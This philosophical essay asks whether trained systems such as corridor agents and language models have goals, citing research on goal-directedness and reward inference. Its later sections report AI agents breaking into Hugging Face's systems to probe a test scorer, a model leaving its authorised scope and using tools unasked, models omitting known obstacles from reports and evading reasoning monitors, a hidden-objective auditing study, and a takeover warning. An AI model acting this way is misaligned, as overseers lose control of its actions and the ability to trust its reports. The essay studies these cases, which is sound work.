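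*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the case of Swampman and notes that language models did not evolve biologically either. This is an objection only if learning can't play the role that evolution does. The paper also argues that a representation's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it, so its origins alone don't determine its function. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from showing that a model's states refer to the world if this isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that if the states do refer, a false statement would be the model's own error rather than just a string of words that a reader takes to be false.

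### Goals from a history of learning

Butlin applies the historical approach to goals. He holds that a system has a goal only if learning has shaped it to do things for the sake of what they lead to. His main example is Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the program moves its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) in the direction of

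*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation.

Suppose the coin in cell 5 is worth 1, γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the program makes each correction in full. When the agent first steps from cell 4 to the coin, the estimate for that step becomes 1. The next time it steps from cell 3 to cell 4, it receives no reward, but the estimate for that step rises to 0.9 because the agent has learned that the step it can take next, to the coin, is worth 1.

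The image classifier AlexNet learned differently. During training it received the correct label for each image, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. Butlin concludes that it has the function of classifying images but no goals. He says the same of language models that have only been pre-trained, because their predictions did not affect their next inputs. By his criteria, a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning could have goals, since each word it produces becomes part of its input and the reward can depend on the whole answer.

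The corridor agent seems to qualify too, because its training strengthened steps according to the reward for the whole trial. Butlin judges actions by whether they contribute to greater reward, so the agent in the failed test would fail at its own goal. Someone who thinks it acquired the goal of going right would say it succeeded.

Butlin also considers a network that learns by supervised training to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does. He denies that the copy has goals, because the value of later rewards explains its training data but played no part in how it learned. He accepts the same conclusion about Swampman. His view implies that two systems can behave identically in every situation although only one of them has a goal. Butlin's aim is to say which standards a system's behaviour falls under, and these can differ even when the behaviour is identical. A critic's doubt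 about whether such a goal helps predict behaviour therefore need not count against his view.

### Where a mind enters

Millikan, Neander and Dretske wanted to explain, without assuming any earlier thoughts, how thoughts can be about things. The selection they rely on must therefore involve no intentions. Training does not meet this requirement if we include the designers, who chose the reward because of what they wanted. The corridor agent's function can't show how content first arises in a world without minds.

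But a relation that a mind helped to cause doesn't need a mind to interpret it afterwards. A breeder may select dogs because she wants them to herd sheep, and the dogs will still respond to sheep when she isn't there. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar distinction about language models. People help to explain how a model's states came to be about uranium, but this doesn't mean the states are about uranium only when somebody reads them that way.

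A defender of the historical accounts can also trace the chain further back, arguing that the designers' wish is about coins because of how they learned and how their ancestors evolved. The chain would then eventually reach processes that involved no thought. This has yet to be established. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no naturalistic theory yet explains how we think about democracy or quarks. A wish about how a simulated agent should behave is also very different from a frog's response to flies.

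The designers' wish matters more directly where selection leaves the target open. If training did not settle whether the first agent was for reaching the coin or for going right, we can still say that it was *supposed* to reach the coin, because its makers wanted it to. But this standard comes from their intention, as in intention-based accounts of artifacts, and not from what the training selected.

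## How goals are inferred from behaviour and from internal states

Nobody can see a goal, so we infer it from what a person, an animal or a program does. With a program, we can also read its internal numbers. A goal could exist before we infer it, just as a bone is already broken when a doctor infers the fracture from a patient's limp. So we need to know whether something about the system makes an inference about its goal right or wrong.

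### Dennett's stances and real patterns

Daniel Dennett held that we can predict a thing's behaviour from three "stances". From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of its construction. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this last way.

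Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions in three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

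In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett denied that goals exist only for the person making the predictions. He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody ever finds that description. Suppose a log records 100 steps by the right-going corridor agent (*b* = 4, *w* = 0), and 98 of them were to the right. Listing the steps takes 100 bits. Recording them as "always right, with two exceptions" and identifying the exceptions takes about 20, whether or not anyone has read the log.

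Dennett also accepted that one set of data can contain several patterns. One observer may prefer a simple description with many exceptions and another a complicated one with few, and both may predict well enough for their purposes. He thought there need not be any deeper fact about which observer has found the system's real beliefs and desires.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. In their experiment, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. One set of hypotheses treats the triangle as a *device*, whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it. The other set treats it as an *agent* that heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from some proportion of mistakes. Let *M*_d be the probability that the device hypotheses together give to the observed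 moves, and *M*_g the probability that the agent hypotheses give them. If both views were equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | moves) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A lower number means a better description, and a difference of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
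|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Switched balloons (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| Switched balloons (agents may change goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |

The run in which the triangle switched balloons appears twice because the verdict depends on what the observer thinks agents can do. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the question of agency "observer-relative", since the answer varies with an observer's prior knowledge and computing power. But the observer who allows for changes of goal has hypotheses that make the same moves far more probable than the other observer's do. They would have done so even if she had never thought of them, so the difference is more than a matter of taste, and in Dennett's terms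 the other observer missed a pattern.

This method would probably class the right-going corridor agent as a device, because "step right" already predicts nearly everything it does. The coin-following agent (*b* = 0, *w* = 4) is more like the thermostat, because "step towards the coin" and "try to reach the coin" are about equally short and predict the same steps.

### Acting as if

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. They ask which goals and beliefs would make its behaviour ideally rational, and leave open whether it really is an agent. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, and an event that counts as success there, which represents its goal. The attribution is permissible if no other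 behaviour would be more likely to succeed in that environment.

The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, so an observer can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of beliefs and goals. When the right-going agent walks away from the coin, we can say that it wants to reach the right-hand end, or that it wants the coin and believes that coins always lie to the right.

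McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system, meaning one that always responds the same way to the same inputs, is *uniquely* optimal under some attribution. One such attribution places the system in an imagined environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A heater stuck in the "on" position would then be assigned the belief that it would fail if it switched off even for a moment. Like an unrestricted mapping, such an attribution merely copies the behaviour it is supposed to explain. So we can't identify agents by asking whether they are optimal for something.

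Attributions do have to be consistent over time. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of having already succeeded and entered room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has failed and entered room Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. If it needs to succeed only once, it should choose B, because its choice makes no difference in room X. We must therefore update the beliefs we attribute to it as though it had not yet succeeded, even though it probably has. McGregor and colleagues show that an attribution updated in this way always remains permissible, but many others usually become permissible too. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank the attributions, and so leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

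### Scoring the corridor agents

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply a ranking. They start with a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and ask how well the assumption that a system pursues *U* predicts what it does. Because a system can pursue something badly, they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. This is the principle of maximum entropy. For a single choice, it gives action *d* in situation *s* the probability

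π_β(*d* | *s*) = e^(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*d*′, *s*)),

where the sum covers all the available actions *d*′. If β is 0, the choice is random. If β is large, the system almost always takes the best action, and if β is negative, it tends to take the worst. With *n* actions available, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of the actual behaviour π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

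where the average covers the situations the system meets and the actions it takes in them. The score is therefore the amount by which the best version of the hypothesis predicts better than random guessing.

We can apply this to an agent's first step from cell 3. Let the utility function "coin" give +1 for a step towards the coin and −1 for a step away from it, and let "right end" give +1 for a step right and −1 for a step left. The right-going agent steps right 98.2% of the time. In training, the coin is always to the right, so the two functions assign the same numbers. With β = 2, each predicts a step to the right with probability 98.2%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

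0.982 × ln 0.982 + 0.018 × ln 0.018 ≈ −0.09.

Random guessing between two actions gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69. Both hypotheses therefore score −0.09 − (−0.69) = 0.60, out of a possible 0.69.

Suppose that in the test the coin is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 5. "Right end" still scores 0.60. But the agent now steps towards the coin only half the time, so the best version of "coin" has β = 0, which is random guessing, and scores 0. The results are reversed for the coin-following agent.

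| Agent and hypothesis | Coin always in cell 5 | Coin in cell 1 or 5 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right-going agent, "coin" | 0.60 | 0 |
| Right-going agent, "right end" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coin-following agent, "coin" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coin-following agent, "right end" | 0.60 | 0 |

The random placement matters because if the coin were in cell 1 in every test, the right-going agent would reliably walk away from it, a negative β would predict this well, and "coin" would score 0.60 again. MacDermott and colleagues note that avoiding something can score as high as pursuing it, and suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance, which would give the coin hypothesis −0.60.

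Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the measure, because halving β gives the same predictions. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. Easy goals get lower scores. In a grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and the best policy's score fell because more policies would do well by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that better.

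However, the score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers consider. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. If a system pursues something nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

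### Rewards that behaviour can't separate

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Often several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, however much of it we observe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how far this ambiguity extends. The best-known case is *potential shaping*, which they credit to Ng and colleagues (1999). Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the run. For a step from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*, replace the reward *R* with

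*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a run through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀),

because everything else cancels. The total changes by an amount that depends only on where the run began, so whatever behaviour was best before is still best.

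In the corridor, suppose the coin is in cell 5, reaching it earns 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 1 for cell 4 and 0 for every other cell. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step from cell 4 to the coin earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the step back from cell 4 to cell 3 earns 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The new function gives a reward for reaching cell 4 and none for reaching the coin, but under both functions the walk from cell 3 to the coin earns a discounted total of 0.9, and going right is the best policy.

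This problem in identifying the agent's goal is mostly a matter of notation. From any given starting point, the two functions rank every way of behaving in the same order, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank days in the same order of warmth. If a goal is such a ranking, the two functions express the same goal.

Other ambiguities are more fundamental. An agent that always takes a best action reveals which actions are best, but not how much worse it considers the others. We could learn more from an agent that makes mistakes. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, in a way described by an exact formula, then unlimited data determine its reward function up to potential shaping and changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. But no amount of data constrains the rewards for situations that never arise, such as those with the coin in cell 1 during the corridor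 agent's training.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, as moving the coin does in the corridor. They also prove that a reward function that fits all the original data may assign arbitrary values to actions that lead to different results in a new environment. The proof assumes that the reward for a step can depend on where the step leads, which many methods of learning rewards don't allow.

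### Separating goals from irrationality

These results assume that we know how the agent turns its goals into actions, and the problem gets much worse if we don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

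At least three such pairs fit an agent that always goes right, even when the coin is on the left:

- It wants to reach the right-hand end, and plans well.
- It wants the coin, but its planning is so poor that it always looks for it on the right.
- It wants to avoid the right-hand end, but always does the opposite of what would serve its wishes.

Moving the coin doesn't distinguish the pairs here, because each one already predicts what the agent will do wherever the coin is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the difficulty only by assuming a particular kind of planner.

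Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual rule of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would give absurd answers about what people want. For any policy, a short program can construct a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account nobody ever makes a mistake. A similarly short program reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function, so describing someone as wanting a thing and planning well is about as simple as describing the same behaviour as wanting to avoid it and planning perversely. A reasonable account of a person has to be more complicated, because it has to record, for example, how far an irrelevant number can influence what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what she will pay for wine.

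They acknowledge two weak points in their argument. How simple something is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and in a contrived language the reasonable account could be the shortest. They also argue, but don't prove, that reasonable accounts are complicated. Still, ordinary languages can express the short programs they describe, so a preference for simplicity alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

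"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. It suggests that people often agree about each other's goals because they share such assumptions. This is the best argument so far that a mind supplies part of the goal, because if two observers knew how a person would behave in every situation and still disagreed about what that person wants, their disagreement would have to come from something other than the behaviour.

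The proof concerns only what we can learn from a policy, so a person might still have a separate reward function and planner. Some programs store a table of rewards and search for the route with the highest total, and we can read such a program to find its reward function and its planner separately. The right-going agent has no such table or search. Its weight for the coin's direction is 0, so if we say that it wants the coin but plans badly, we attribute to it a goal that no part of it represents. Reversing the signs matters less for programs. A program that stores costs and looks for the lowest total behaves the same as one that stores rewards and looks for the highest, and it is hard to see what fact could make either description wrong.

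### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and several of their examples challenge the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. In the original example, a mouse in a grid may or may not be heading for some cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting it, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching hard from one that is wandering about. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is again as good as any other. They say that whether this mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model. If we record only that the mouse ends up in the hole, its score is 0. If we also record which side it entered from, a mouse that always goes left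 can get a high score for entering from that side.

Their most general case is how finely to describe a goal. We can always add a condition, such as that the cheese be mozzarella or that the mouse eat it today, and they see no general way to tell whether a system's goal includes that condition. In another case, two mice each have to guess what the other will do. If both compete for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing, and calculating the best move quickly becomes intractable.

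They infer from cases like these that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They don't object to using the scores, as long as researchers state the assumptions.

The cases are less damaging than they look. A maze without cheese is a bad place to find out whether a mouse wants cheese, because mice that want it and mice that don't can behave the same way there, even if they would behave differently with cheese in the maze. With two mice, the difficulty is in the calculation, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence that nothing is there.

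Something can be relative to a model without being supplied by an observer. Someone has to choose the utility function and the coin's positions before scoring the right-going agent, but this choice doesn't settle the scores, just as choosing to compare two men by height doesn't settle which is taller. Once the choice is made, the scores of 0.60 for "right end" and 0 for "coin" follow from how the agent behaves, and anyone who gets different scores has made an arithmetical mistake. The fit between a system's behaviour and a model is therefore an internal relation, as a match is.

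When we say what a system's goal is, we usually mean more than this reply establishes, since several models may fit the same system. We still need to know whether anything favours one of them over the others. Sometimes a further test does, as when placing the coin at random shows whether an agent is heading for the coin or for the right end of the level.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to design such tests. On its simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway,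 he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The same reasoning helps us choose between some finer descriptions of the mouse's goal. If we feed the mouse and it then ignores the cheese, it was after relief from hunger. If we swap the mozzarella for cheddar and it runs just as fast, it didn't want mozzarella in particular.

How the mouse would behave in these tests is a fact about the mouse, even if no one runs them. But there may not be a precise answer for every condition we add to a description of its goal. If nothing in the mouse distinguishes today's cheese from tomorrow's, its goal is less specific than our descriptions, and someone who insists on a more specific goal is adding to it.

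The tests also assume a flexible agent. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities if the agent responds optimally to every relevant change and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. If we give the coin-following agent its coin at the start, whatever it does afterwards, it will still walk to the coin's cell, because its only input is the coin's direction and it can't detect that it has already been given the coin. This behaviour is better explained by a fixed response than by a goal other than the coin, and talk of what the agent intends adds little to a description of that response.

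### Looking inside networks

If goals are features of a system, we might hope to find traces of them in its parameters. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this in a simple setting by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its parameters, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to the many ways networks can implement the same goal, which leave no particular arrangement of parameters to identify it by.

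The classifiers couldn't extract the difference between the networks from their raw parameters, but the experiment doesn't show that the information was missing. A network's parameters determine all its answers, so anyone who ran the networks on examples of both tasks could presumably have told them apart. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, and by Butlin's criteria, for example, they would have no goals.

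Xu and Rivera (2024) had more success with a different approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They reasoned that an agent must look further ahead when rewards are rare than when they are frequent, so they compared policies that solve problems with rare rewards against other policies. They randomly generated 10,000 decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, then found the best policy for half of them and picked random policies for the rest. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever kept the agent in the same state, which random policies did more often.

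They then fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematical word problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these versions by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and tested it on versions fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier put the three groups in the correct order, from one token to ten to all, and recognised the versions trained on every token with an accuracy above 70%.

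So training can leave traces in a network that carry over to new material. But the classifier detected how much of each answer had counted in training. Xu and Rivera call this goal-directedness because they see an analogy between learning from a few words and pursuing a distant reward. Their experiment with the language model doesn't test that analogy. All the versions were learning to solve the same sort of problem, and it isn't obvious that any had more of a goal than the others.

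A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combines evidence from behaviour and internal states. It compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, changes the environment in controlled ways, and sets tasks with several goals, some of which are implicit or useful only as steps towards another. It also uses small classifiers called probes to test whether information relevant to the goal can be read from the model's activations before and after it reasons about what to do.

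Combining the methods in this way tells us more than using either alone, because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. The right-going corridor agent receives the coin's direction as an input, so a probe could decode it perfectly. But the agent gives that input a weight of 0, so its steps would be the same without it. To find out whether the information affects the agent's behaviour, we have to intervene on it, as in causal abstraction.

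### Tests with a known objective

Another approach is to give a system an objective and see how well the system pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out that ordinary test scores don't separate a model's abilities from how fully it uses them on a given task. They first measured each ability separately, then compared the model's performance on a larger task with what those abilities should allow.

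Suppose a model correctly identifies the tallest block 90% of the time and correctly stacks blocks 90% of the time when given each task alone. If it applied both skills to a task that needs both, it should succeed about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, a lack of these two skills doesn't explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

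The gap between 50% and 81% would be a fact about the model, but it has more than one possible explanation. Combining two skills may itself be a skill the model lacks, or the model might be pursuing something other than what it was told to do, such as finishing quickly. The method measures how far a model pursues a given goal, so it can't be used to identify what other goals the model might have.

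Auditors sometimes have to discover an objective that someone else has trained into a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first taught a language model about errors supposedly made by reward models, which predict raters' judgments. One such error was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others too, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

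Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, provoking it to behave in revealing ways and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

Three teams of auditors independently identified the goal that researchers had trained into the model, which would be surprising if auditors simply projected goals onto models. The model's behaviour in new cases is even stronger evidence. The hypothesis that it does whatever it believes reward models favour correctly predicts that it will exploit errors it had only read about, whereas a list of the habits it had been rewarded for does not. Dennett had this kind of predictive advantage in mind when he called a pattern real.

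However, the agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it appears. They were looking for something concerning and shared many assumptions with the people who had hidden it, so they were likely to divide the model's behaviour into goals and mistakes in the same way. A team that searches the training data may also learn what the researchers were trying to produce before learning whether they succeeded. In the corridor example, a team searching the training data would find thousands of rewards for reaching the coin, even though the agent would still go right.

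## What each answer implies for saying that a trained system has a goal

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's language models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' computer security skills. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined the agents' records and concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the test (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In September, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen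 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The first statement describes what the agents were trying to do, and the second describes a model departing from what its developers authorised. People also ask whether such systems have interests of their own. What would make these statements true depends partly on what relations are. Scotus thought they are distinct features of things, Ockham thought they are nothing beyond the things and their ordinary features, and Auriol thought they exist only in a mind's apprehension. The view that goals belong to the best interpretation of behaviour is only about goals, so we can combine it with any of these three views of relations.

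### Departing from an authorisation

What developers authorise can differ from what they want. Suppose the corridor designers want the agent to reach the coin but forbid it to enter cell 1. If the coin is in cell 1 and the agent goes there, its output matches their objective, but they did not authorise it. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have had a similar problem. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

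A system can depart from what its designers authorised without having a goal or recognising the limit. A departure requires only an authorisation with some content and an action that falls outside it. If the designers allow nothing into cell 1 and a hidden magnet pulls an iron ball there, the ball has gone where they did not allow it to go. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the July attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. That recognition makes the incident more worrying, but the attack would have been just as unauthorised without it.

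A follower of Scotus would say that an unauthorised action lacks conformity to the authorisation, which is a feature in addition to the action and the authorisation. For Ockham, those two are enough to make the action unauthorised. For Auriol, the action departs from the authorisation only once a tester compares them.

Whether a system has departed from what it was authorised to do depends on interpretation only when someone has to interpret the authorisation. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to external tools or services without asking. If nobody had said whether it could use them, someone would have to decide whether silence meant permission or refusal, and would thereby supply part of the authorisation, as in the case of the two coins.

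Jain's statement was about how reliably the model stayed in scope, which depends on its behavior across many tests. OpenAI had to decide how much reliability to require, and Jain described this as a trade-off, since an agent that stops at every obstacle is also not much use. But OpenAI's choice of standard did not determine whether the model met it. Comparisons between models don't need a standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an earlier model as stronger than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope", which is a comparison of two test records.

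Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that this model and a companion performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". We can check whether a report leaves out an obstacle by comparing it with the work, but the word "known" adds a claim about the model's internal states. So does "deceptive", which according to Rai was OpenAI's word for some of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, because a report that misstates what the model did is deceptive only if misleading someone was, in some sense, its purpose.

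### Trying to do something

A system can try to do something and fail, so we can't tell from the result alone what it was trying to do. When the July agents attacked Hugging Face, they had already found a general way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most of those that joined the attack did so to learn more about the scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had at first assumed that they attacked to steal the answers, as she explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026).

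Her reasoning fits Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which is whether an agent would still act if it were certain to get the supposed goal anyway. The agents could get the answers without attacking, but they still attacked, so they were not after the answers alone.

The investigators' explanation also relies on the agents having a false belief. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented the check that worried the agents, so the real scorer can't explain why agents with the right answers kept looking for ways around it. The investigators had to say how the agents represented the scorer as well as what they wanted from it. We never need either description to establish that an action was unauthorised.

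A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler goal, that the system was "trying very hard to complete the task" and found other things useful along the way. The two accounts overlap, since getting past the scorer was a means of passing the test. But Cotra reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about passing its own task would not do this, so the goal in the simpler account must at least be broader than that.

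The investigators' sentence about the attack summarises the varied reasons of about 700 agents. In a summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked, but that others included finding solutions to specific tasks. So the sentence can be true of the attack as a whole even if it is false of a particular agent.

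A follower of Aquinas can't describe trying to bring about an outcome as a real relation to that outcome, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. He could say instead that the agent is related to something that does exist, such as the scorer, or that some state of the agent is directed at the outcome without being related to it. To say that the agent has a goal, a reductive realist needs only its internal states and what they would lead it to do in other circumstances.

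For Auriol, if trying is a relation between a system and an outcome, then some mind has to consider the two together. That mind might be the system's own, since an agent that keeps comparing its present situation with a target seems to make the comparison Auriol requires. But this comparison might be arithmetic rather than apprehension, and we can't determine which from a theory of relations.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that Dennett makes agency seem to depend on the observer by equating it with predictability from the intentional stance. List instead treats a successful explanation as *evidence* of agency, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that its owner can drive, but having a licence is not the same as being able to drive.

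List and Dennett would usually agree about particular systems, but they might disagree about a program that looks up each move in an enormous table and behaves exactly as if it wanted to win. If no other description predicts its moves as well, Dennett has reason to say that it wants to win. List can say that the evidence misled us, because he defines desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states, and the program may contain nothing that plays that role.

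On either view, the investigators could be wrong about the July agents. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They also relied on written reasoning, which does not always show what determines a model's output. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, models sometimes worked out the right number and then chose the wrong letter. This kind of evidence may also get weaker. In a finding quoted by Zvi, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

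### The verdicts side by side

A system has interests of its own if things can go well or badly for it. The table shows what each view requires for this and for the other two statements.

| View | "It departed from what its developers authorised" | "It was trying to do X" | "It has interests of its own" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations are distinct features of things | The action lacks a further feature, conformity to the authorisation | A state of the system has a further feature that directs it at X or at something existing that X involves | Some events have a further feature, being good or bad for the system |
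| Only the terms and their features exist | The action is of a kind that the authorisation excludes | The system's internal states make it act in ways suited to bringing about X | The system has desires, feelings or whatever else interests require, and events can satisfy or frustrate them |
| Relations exist only in apprehension | Someone compares the action with the authorisation and finds it outside | Some mind, perhaps the system's own, considers its state together with X | Some mind, perhaps the system's own, considers an event as good or bad for it |
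| Goals belong to the best interpretation | As in one of the rows above, because the statement ascribes no goal | The interpretation that best explains and predicts its behaviour gives it the aim X | The best interpretation gives it desires, and having desires is enough for having interests |

Only the third view implies that a statement that a system has a goal cannot be true until a mind considers the matter. The fourth view requires a certain interpretation to be the best one, and it can be the best one before anyone thinks of it.

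### Prediction, warning and blame

The goal that the investigators ascribed to the July agents is useful for prediction, which it would not be if an observer could give a system any goal she liked. If those agents had learned that the scorer did not check how they got their answers, we would expect most of them to hand in the answers and lose interest in Hugging Face. Someone who thinks goals are only part of the best interpretation can make this prediction as confidently as someone who thinks they are real features of the agents, because both rely on the same regularities in behaviour.

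Warnings depend on predictions about circumstances that have not arisen yet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to ask after incidents like the Hugging Face one, including whether the agent would have been willing to do something more severe in different circumstances. Knowing that an agent left its authorised scope doesn't answer this question, since a one-off fault might have been the cause. If we also know what the agent was trying to do, we have some idea of what it would do next.

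Cotra warns that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, which could eventually lead to a takeover. The goal she found supports only part of this warning. Agents that want to fool an automatic scorer have no particular reason to hide from people, and Greenblatt reports that these agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but she relies on what they were able to do and on the possibility that later agents will direct the same abilities at human investigators. Her warning could therefore be reasonable even if we never settled whether the July agents had goals, but she needs an argument that later agents' behaviour will change in this way.

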